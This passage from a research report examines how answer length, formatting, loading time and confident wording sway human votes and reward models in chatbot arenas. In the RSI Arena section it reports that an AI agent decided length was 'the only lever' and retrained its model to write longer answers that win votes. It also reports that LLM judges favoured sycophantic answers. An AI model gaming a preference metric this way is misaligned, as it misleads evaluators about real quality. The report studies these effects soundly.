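The style coefficients so far all describe voters on one website, who may have unusual tastes. Three other arenas draw different people, and longer and more formatted answers tended to win on all of them. Compar:IA is a French government site that many people use at school or university, SEAL Showdown collects votes from people who are already chatting with a model, and RSI Arena collected its votes online and at a research conference. The French votes can also be used to test whether adjusting for style brings a ranking closer to what models can do, a test that Chatbot Arena's operators did not report in 2024.

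### The French voters and their votes

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened Compar:IA in October 2024. Visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote, much as on Chatbot Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the site, report in *compar:IA* that it had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that about 89% of its data was in French.

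Compar:IA visitors need no account, and the site does not record their age, education or occupation. They tend to be people interested in AI or digital tools, and outreach through schools and other institutions adds to this skew. Because the site may publish any prompt, people also avoid asking about confidential work. Its users differ from Chatbot Arena's, but they are not representative of the French population either.

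Termignon and colleagues warned that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers might beat equally informative ones, and that some people might vote without reading both answers carefully. In the September 2026 preprint *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent estimated how strongly style was associated with winning in 137,113 French battles between 116 models, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, so he has a stake in how its ranking looks, though the study's main result is not favourable to the site, which turns style control on by default.

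The researchers measured only the text that was visible when each person voted. In 11.2% of battles the conversation continued after the vote, so counting later answers would have linked votes to text the voter had not yet seen. They also removed any hidden reasoning a model produced before its answer.

### What happens as features are added

Like LMSYS, the French study adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model. It uses the raw difference between two answers' counts, whereas LMSYS divides that difference by the sum of the counts. In the French study, twenty bold phrases against one is therefore a much larger difference than one against none. One standard deviation is also a different quantity in the two studies, so their coefficients are not directly comparable.

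The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer that was one standard deviation ahead on a feature, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Feature alone | All five formatting features | Length and language added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
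| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These advantages are modest in a single vote. If two answers are otherwise equal, 19.0% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning, and 11.0% higher odds mean just under 53%. The last column covers only the 127,092 battles with every language measure, but this restriction doesn't explain the drop in the figure for bold text, which was +20.4% in those same battles when only formatting was included.

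The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the average share of distinct words in a 50-word window moved through each answer. Unlike a simple count of distinct words, this measure hardly depends on an answer's length. The association remained when they removed common function words (+11.7%), removed capitalised words to roughly exclude names (+13.3%), or used another measure of variety (+12.7%).

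The effect of vocabulary variety, one of the strongest "style" results in the study, may partly reflect what the answers said. An answer that gives specific examples and technical terms will use a wider range of words than one that keeps restating the same point. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore avoid calling vocabulary variety "richness of language".

The estimates also varied by kind of request. The estimate for bold text was positive in all 14 subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, although the margins of error are wide for subjects with less data. Code blocks were associated with winning when people asked for code (+13.1%) and with losing when they asked for writing help (−6.1%). For translation, the estimate for bold text was negative (−11.8%) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers sorted requests by keyword and did not check the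 sorting's accuracy, so the results by task are exploratory.

### Why the features cannot be credited separately

As on Chatbot Arena, long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so a voter who picks a long answer is usually picking the formatting too. A regression can separate the effects of length and formatting only by using exceptions, such as long answers in plain paragraphs and short ones full of bold text. If these exceptions are rare, or come mostly from unusual requests such as stories, the estimates for each feature are unreliable.

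The numbers in the table shrink because of this overlap. Controlling for the other formatting features reduces the apparent effects of headers and lists by about 60% each. Also controlling for length and language cuts the remaining effect of bold text by nearly half. Neither the +27.0% nor the +11.0% is the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer.

The 8.3% advantage for length probably understates its effect, because the full French formula also includes the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Longer texts repeat more words, so this ratio falls with length and acts as a second measure of it. An answer one standard deviation lower on the ratio had about 36% higher odds of winning, and some of that is probably due to length. The 8.3% figure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict LMSYS's finding that length matters far more than formatting.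 When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features without the language measures, length had the largest coefficient.

RSI Arena uses the same relative differences as LMSYS, so its style coefficients can be compared with Chatbot Arena's. Ten AI agents each trained a model from the same starting point, and people voted on the results. The agents then trained their models further with those votes as feedback, and a second arena compared the new versions. Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately for each round.

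| Feature | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |
| Sum of the four | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.323 |

Between the rounds, the coefficient for bold text disappeared and the one for length more than doubled. Voters' tastes are unlikely to have changed so much within weeks. The estimates are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, and their margins of error are wide. The combined effect of the four features was much steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four would have had a 66% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent in the first round and a 67% chance in the second. Both rounds therefore support a combined advantage for long, formatted answers, but their results conflict on which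 features mattered.

The same calculation gives 58% for Chatbot Arena in 2024. The figure may be larger for RSI Arena because its models all came from the same base model and may have differed less in knowledge. It may also be larger because some of them wrote answers too short to be useful, in which case the length coefficient includes a reasonable preference for complete answers.

### How often the longer answer won

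Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, opened SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Showdown interrupts people who are using Scale's chat application and asks them to compare the model they are using with an unnamed second model, whereas most arenas ask visitors to come and judge models. People can decline before seeing either answer. If they vote, the conversation continues from the answer they preferred, which gives them some reason to choose one that helps them.

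Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives a median user age of 31. About a third of users were in Asia and a quarter in North America, and English was the main language for 65%. Scale reports that 89% had a college degree, but its definitions count people who are still studying. About 60% of users took part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles supplied 95% of the total, so a few heavy users could not have produced the results.

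An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the left and right positions made no difference, about 13% of these battles were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

RSI Arena's 72% preference for the longer answer is based on 999 votes from its first round. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times the length of the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times the length. Each of these groups has at most 220 votes, so the 57% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Neither arena adjusted these percentages for model strength.

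Extra length seems to matter most when answers are short. In the French data, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Voters may want complete answers, since the second paragraph of an explanation usually adds more than the tenth. The pattern could also reflect a preference for length itself, because readers may notice a given difference less when both answers are long.

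The AI agents in RSI Arena also noticed the pattern. Huang and colleagues report that one agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever" and changed its instructions and training data to encourage longer answers. In the second round, the model whose typical answer had grown more than eightfold gained the most.

Other models did well without writing longer answers. The model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's reference model after style control. The model trained by StepFun's Step 5 Preview kept its answers at about the same length and gained 98 points on the reference model. Either something other than length improved in that case, or voters in the second round judged the model differently.

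### Adjusting for waiting time

Showdown displays answers as the models produce them, so users can see which one takes longer. Scale AI adds this difference in loading time to the rating formula, along with differences in length and the amount of Markdown. It also accounts for any advantage the current model has from already being part of the conversation.

Showdown users preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers, as on other arenas, but also answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Compar:IA's operators had worried that people would instead mark down slow models.

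One possible explanation is that slower answers are sometimes better. Some models can spend extra time working through a problem before they reply. When Scale compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without this "thinking", the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts and about the same on easier ones, which were much more common. If the extra work improves an answer, adjusting for the wait also removes some of the improvement, which is the same problem as with adjusting for length.

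The choice of controls had a large effect on some ranks:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell the most when Scale controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often sent plain text, because Scale did not ask models to use Markdown. It rose from ninth to fifth when Scale adjusted for formatting alone, then returned to ninth when Scale applied all three controls. Because o3's rank ranged from fifth to eleventh depending on the control, the adjusted rank is not a direct measurement of capability, although Scale says its controls isolate models' core capabilities.

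Scale does not release the votes behind its Showdown ranking, because developers could use them to train models to do well on it. As a result, nobody outside the company can test other versions of the formula. Scale's report gives the direction of the style effects and the changes in rank, but no coefficients.

### First answers and longer conversations

Compar:IA users can vote after one exchange or keep talking to both models before voting. In the formatting-only analysis, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7.4% when they voted after a longer conversation. The first figure is well above the overall 19.0% partly because this analysis limits the influence of extreme differences. Adding length and language to the analysis gave lower figures but a similar contrast, 15.8% against 3.1%. The advantage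 of a varied vocabulary differed little, at 16.2% after one exchange and 13.7% after a longer conversation.

Bold text may make a good first impression that people stop caring about once they have read more. The data are compatible with this, but people chose whether to continue, and only 11.3% of the battles were longer conversations. Those who continued may have had harder problems, found the first two answers equally good, or been more careful readers who would have paid little attention to bold text after one exchange too. The subject of the conversation does not seem to explain the contrast, which barely changed when the researchers let the effects of formatting differ between subjects.

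The way the study counts formatting could also contribute. The study adds up the bold text in all the answers a voter saw, so ten extra bold phrases count the same in a single answer as they do spread across four, where they are less obvious. This would make bold text look less important in long conversations even if voters had not changed. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the study counts list items the same way, and their advantage fell only from 9.0% to 7.8%.

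Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold text and headers help readers find the main points, and that this help matters more when voters have little else to judge by. An experiment could test this by adding or removing formatting at random. If the hypothesis is right, the change should affect votes more after one exchange than after several.

### Do adjusted rankings follow ability more closely?

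Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, fell 33. The more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. As on Chatbot Arena, changes in rank can exaggerate changes in rating. Adjusting for formatting alone still lowered Mistral Large by 21 places, but it changed the predicted winner in only 5.3% of battles.

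In July 2026, switching on style control on the site's own leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people who follow AI would find the adjusted order more believable, as Chatbot Arena's users did when style control moved Claude up in 2024. That is weak evidence that the adjustment is correct, because their expectations come from other rankings and personal experience. The adjusted leaderboard also still ranked the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite far above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

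A better test is to compare the rankings with capability benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks rather than by votes. If style only distorted the votes, removing its effect should bring the rankings closer to the benchmark order. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

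| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
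| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest of these measures, because the research group Epoch AI builds it from many separate tests. Controlling for formatting changed the ranking's correlation with the index by −0.014 (95% interval −0.079 to +0.054), and controlling for all features changed it by −0.081 (−0.199 to +0.005). Both intervals include zero, so the study does not establish that adjustment made the ranking worse. But they suggest that any improvement was small, and close to zero when all features were controlled for.

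None of the other benchmarks gives clear support for adjustment. The formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven, and the full control lowered it on six. The exception is Aider Polyglot, where the result is based on ten models and is very uncertain. The seven results are not independent, since models that do well on one test often do well on others.

A likely reason is that style and ability are related. On Compar:IA, models that used more bold text, headers and lists also had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. If capable models tend to format more, a ranking that ignores formatting loses some information about ability.

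That would not prove voters were right to reward formatting. Newer models may be more capable because of better training and also format more because their developers trained them on votes. A voter impressed only by bold text would then often choose the more capable model by accident. The raw ranking would match the benchmarks well, even though the bold text made no answer better.

The benchmarks also leave out much of what voters may want. A test of advanced mathematics, for example, does not measure whether a student can follow the model's explanation. An adjusted ranking could therefore identify helpful models better and still match the benchmarks less closely. The comparison with Epoch's index also omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved the most on the public leaderboard, because the researchers could not match them to scores in the index.

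The results differed when the researchers compared the French ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which also comes from votes. Controlling for formatting brought the French ranking slightly closer to all four versions of Chatbot Arena's that they tried. For instance, its correlation with the overall style-controlled version rose from 0.768 to 0.808. None of these gains was statistically clear, and the full control lowered all four correlations.

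RSI Arena's results are also inconclusive. In its first round, the correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second, it was 0.19 without style control and 0.30 with it. Huang and colleagues compared only ten models, so a correlation below about 0.65 could easily arise by chance.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and style-adjusted rankings side by side, without presenting either as the true order. The difference between a model's two ranks then shows how much its position depends on the treatment of style. They also recommend randomised trials that vary formatting while keeping content fixed, like those Chatbot Arena's operators planned in 2024.

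## Rewriting answers while keeping their content fixed

Longer answers usually contain more information, so votes on ordinary answers, even with style control, do not show whether people prefer the length or the information. Researchers try to get around this with content-fixed pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, such as length, and otherwise say the same thing as nearly as possible. If people still choose the longer version, extra information cannot be the reason, provided the rewriting added none.

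### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

The easiest way to make such a pair is to have a language model rewrite an answer, but models also make changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property they told it to alter. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore mix the effect of that property with the effect of better spelling.

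Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. Starting from an answer *y* without the feature, the model first adds the feature and then removes it from the version it has just written. The researchers set the original aside and compare the two rewrites:

δ = R(Re(*y*, with)) − R(Re(Re(*y*, with), without))

Here Re is a rewrite with or without the feature, and R is a reward model's score for the result. Both versions now have corrected spelling and the rewriting model's usual phrasing, so these side effects should cancel. The average of δ over many answers estimates the feature's effect.

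Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They inserted typos only into reviews that started with one. In one example, the misspelled original scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing these two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but kept the correct spelling. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across many reviews, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many typos the researchers inserted, while the errors of the simpler methods grew.

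The method assumes that the accidental changes are of the same kind whichever way the model rewrites, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption may not hold for length. A model that lengthens an answer has to find more to write, and it may add a fact or a mistake. When it later shortens the answer, it may cut something other than what it added.

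Reber and colleagues applied the method to real reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. They concluded that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Five features and two kinds of judge

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. It studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (mentioning many points without detailing any).

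For each feature, the researchers started with 100 questions and had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is "just lazy". The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The participants could choose either answer or a tie, and had to give a reason. Judging vagueness required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

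Four reward models scored the same pairs. The researchers also used three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as LLM judges, asking them to pick the better answer in each pair.

Two measures summarise the results. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a judge chooses the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from that of the human majority. With five invented pairs, they work like this:

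| Pair | Human majority | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer | Longer |
| 2 | Longer | Shorter |
| 3 | Shorter | Longer |
| 4 | Shorter | Longer |
| 5 | Shorter | Shorter |

The people have a skew of 2/5, or 40%, and the model has a skew of 3/5, or 60%. They differ on pairs 2, 3 and 4, so miscalibration is also 60%. A model and people can have equal skews and still prefer different answers. If the model had chosen the shorter answer in pair 4, both skews would be 40%, but the model and the people would still disagree on pairs 2 and 3.

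### People rejected padding and chose structure

The table shows how often people and the four reward models chose the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | Human majority | Reward models | Miscalibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | about 15% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 41% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | below 44% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
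| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% | over 50% |

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The figure for length can be calculated from this average and the other four rows. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided.

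The wordier answer won in only 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority (33.7%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 44%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Arenas show the opposite pattern, with the longer answer winning 72% of decisive votes in one case. If arena visitors judge as these participants did, longer answers win there because of what the extra words contain or something else that accompanies length.

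The structured version still won 85 of 95 pairs after the rewriting, with an interval of about 82% to 94%. However, taking the majority of three people's choices exaggerates a preference. If each person independently chose the structured version 80% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time.

Ordinary pairs of answers can be misleading, as the results for jargon show. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models, which they describe as human choices. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Among the rewritten pairs, the version with more jargon won only 20.9% of the time. People may have chosen technical answers in the training data because those answers were more expert, and disliked the terminology once the rest of the answer was the same. Structured answers won more often in the rewritten pairs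 (89.5%) than in the training data (65.5%).

The researchers also measured how strongly each of the five features correlated with the choices. The correlations averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the two averages also have opposite signs. The human average combines a preference for structure with an aversion to padding and jargon, so it does not indicate a mild dislike of style in general.

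Most of the agreement between reward models and people on structure comes from a common preference for structured answers. They disagreed on about 15% of pairs, and two judges who each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, with exceptions picked at random, would disagree on only 19%. There is therefore little sign that the models favoured prose in the same cases as people did. On jargon, the models agreed with people no more often than would be expected by chance, given how often each chose the version with more jargon.

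People did not agree closely with each other about length either. The published agreement rates imply that all three participants made the same choice in only 14 of the 89 length pairs, compared with 40 of the 95 structure pairs. If each participant had picked one of the two answers at random, all three would have matched in about 22 of the 89. Some of the split verdicts probably include a vote for a tie. The group leaned towards the shorter answers, but three other people could easily have reached a different verdict on any one pair. Some of the reward models' disagreement with the majority must come from this noise.

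### How far the results reach

GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer but "change *nothing* else", which is almost a request for padding. The starting answers were also GPT-4o's attempts to be as helpful as possible, so they were probably already complete. The experiment therefore tests whether people like a sufficient answer better when it has more words, not whether they prefer a full explanation to a two-line answer. On Compar:IA, extra length was much more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones.

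The rewrites also changed more than length. In one of the paper's examples, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification" that also recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day. People who rejected an answer like this might have disliked its clumsy wording rather than its length, and those who chose it might have wanted the advice.

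The structure result has its own weaknesses. Participants were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made them give formatting more weight. One-sentence questions, such as what the benefits of exercise are, also suit lists better than requests for essays or poems do. And the prompt that the paper prints for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing mistake, because if that prompt had been used, both versions would have kept their lists and people would be unlikely to have had such a clear preference.

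The participants also differed from most arena visitors in that they knew careless work might go unpaid and had to justify each choice. A hurried visitor might still mistake a long answer for a thorough one. The vagueness result is the least reliable, because the people who judged those pairs had designed the study and could probably recognise the vague version.

### Training a reward model to ignore the features

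Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add that feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on the new pairs, keeping the original winner as the correct choice. The aim was to teach the models that adding a feature such as jargon does not make a worse answer the better one. Each correction used between 500 and 1,000 altered pairs, and the corrections for structure and jargon also used a few hundred ordinary pairs.

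| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The corrected models chose vague and jargon-heavy answers less often and agreed with people more. For length, their rate of choosing the wordier answer moved closer to people's, but their agreement with people on individual pairs improved too little to distinguish from zero. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

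The correction for structure seems to have been a mistake. The models already chose structured answers as often as people did, and after the correction they did so about 10 points less often. This method requires deciding in advance that a feature is undesirable, and here the human choices suggested that structure was not.

### Explanations of different lengths

Other researchers have varied length directly for human readers, though they usually showed each person one version instead of two. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answer to a question stayed the same, but different people saw it with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending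 on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they gave a correct answer a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one about 54% of the time, compared with 57% with no explanation. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

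This is better evidence of a shared bias than the arena votes, because people treated length as a sign of accuracy when it was not. It is consistent with the aversion to padding that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The long explanations added reasons as well as words, and readers who see only one version cannot tell that a shorter one would have been enough. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers, so the result may not hold for questions about familiar subjects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in an experiment that added or removed explanations. People rated answers with explanations more highly and relied on them more, even when the answers were wrong.

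Readers may gain little from longer answers when they are trying to get something done. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people prepared for medical appointments with either a standard or a concise version of an AI assistant. The two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome, including the clinical ratings and the participants' survey answers. 66.3% of standard sessions and 68.0% of concise ones were rated comprehensive throughout.

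A study of AI tutoring, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), statistically separates the length of replies from their content. Students showed more understanding after replies with concrete elaboration, but each additional 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding. The tutor may have written more when a student was already struggling, so the study does not show that shorter replies would help. It recommends experiments that vary length and concrete elaboration separately.

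### The same words, shown at once or gradually

Compar:IA's attempt to save money produced the closest thing to a randomised presentation trial in an arena. In March 2026 the site began to store models' first answers and reuse some of them when another visitor typed the same prompt. A random draw decided whether the visitor saw a stored answer or a new one. New answers appeared gradually, as the model produced them. The developers meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a fault shortened the pauses, so the typical stored answer appeared in full in 0.3 seconds.

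Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used this draw in *Worth the Wait?* to test whether the way an answer appears affects votes. Stored answers won 22% of decisive votes against new ones. After adjusting for the prompt and the pair of models, they estimated that appearing at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4.

Different wording cannot explain the gap. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. This second comparison was not randomised, but its result is close to that of the randomised one.

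Many of the prompts were simple questions that visitors often repeat, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most common prompts supplied 62% of the answers in the draw. But the disadvantage was larger for long answers, at about 48 points for those over 1,500 characters compared with 19 points for those under 300.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Voters may give an answer credit for effort when they can watch the model write it, or they may find text easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. Waiting itself does not seem to help. When congestion at model providers slowed answers that were already appearing gradually, those answers did not win detectably more often, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points per doubling of the wait. This makes it less likely that users of Scale's Showdown favoured slow answers because of the delay itself, although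 the two sites differ.

Voters on Compar:IA can attach a reason to their choice. When an identical text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Some would presumably withdraw those complaints if they learned the words were the same. The reasons are also unreliable evidence of what decided a vote, since a voter who calls an answer "complete" may be responding to how it appeared on the screen.

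## Confident wording and the errors raters miss

People who read a long explanation tend to trust the answer more, whether or not it is right. A confident tone may have the same effect, but testing this takes more than votes, because someone has to check which answers are false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked language models' answers for errors in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on how tone affects the evaluation of models. They first measured which kinds of error lower people's ratings. They then made models sound more or less assertive, and compared the errors raters noticed with those the researchers found themselves.

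### How much factual errors lower a rating

In the first study, four language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do everyday tasks. The 900 outputs included human-written texts for comparison. One group of paid raters marked each output for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored each output overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

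Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Inconsistency here means misrepresenting information in the request, such as the article to be summarised.

Raters may not have noticed the false statements. Anyone can see a refusal, but finding a factual error usually means looking something up. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, raters agreed with each other at 0.94 on refusals and only 0.64 on factual errors. The regression also relied on ordinary raters to say which outputs contained factual errors. If they missed many, the regression would understate how much people mind the errors they know about.

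Raters who had to look for errors before scoring gave scores that correlated more strongly with the errors. This suggests that checking changes what people reward, but the same raters marked the errors and gave the scores, which would raise the correlation anyway.

People's overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

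### Telling models to sound cautious or authoritative

In the second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction to some prompts and left the others unchanged. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The other two were to use simple language and to use complex language.

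Five models produced 1,500 outputs in this way. Separate groups of raters judged the outputs for overall quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, authors |
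|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The authors found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the raters found the fewest. Raters reported factual errors a little over half as often as the authors did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect.

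The instructions asked raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but few can have looked up every claim. Raters earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

The authors' percentages come from small samples: 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The gap between authors and raters was 17 percentage points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 32 points. It was only about 6 points larger for assertive answers than for ordinary ones, which could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that caution makes raters suspicious than that extra assertiveness reassures them.

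The published rates also do not show whether raters and authors marked the same answers. Some of the 7.1% may be false alarms by raters who suspected a mistake because the answer sounded unsure. In that case, tone would still have influenced their judgement of the facts, but they would not have been better at finding errors in cautious answers. The authors also knew their hypothesis and could probably tell which answers were assertive when they checked them.

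### Why missed errors are better evidence of bias than high ratings

Raters gave higher quality scores to answers they considered more assertive, with a strong correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether assertive wording raises the score or good answers seem assertive because they are good. The form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an explanation can be persuasive because it is clear and correct.

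The instructions also changed what the answers said. When Cohere's Command model was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that it did not know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. When told to be assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. Someone who wanted sloe gin would prefer the recipe whatever its tone. The authors counted relevance problems in 14.6% of the cautious answers and 5.3% of the assertive ones.

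The missed errors are harder to explain as a reasonable preference. The researchers had asked these raters to find false statements, and whether a statement is false does not depend on the rater's taste. A rater who overlooked one because it sounded authoritative would presumably want to correct the mistake. The missed errors therefore fit the definition of a shared bias much better than high scores for confident answers do.

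Refusals complicate both results. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. People give refusals low scores because a refusal doesn't give them what they asked for, so counting refusals as cautious answers makes caution itself look unpopular. Refusals also contain few factual claims, so including them would lower the error rate. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison and reached similar conclusions with them included, but they do not say whether the 0.68 correlation includes refusals.

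Leaving out refusals also skews the comparison if the models refused mainly when they knew little, because the remaining cautious answers were then to easier prompts. These answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Pairs of answers that make the same claim, true or false, in confident and cautious wording would avoid both problems.

### A penalty for hedging more than a reward for certainty

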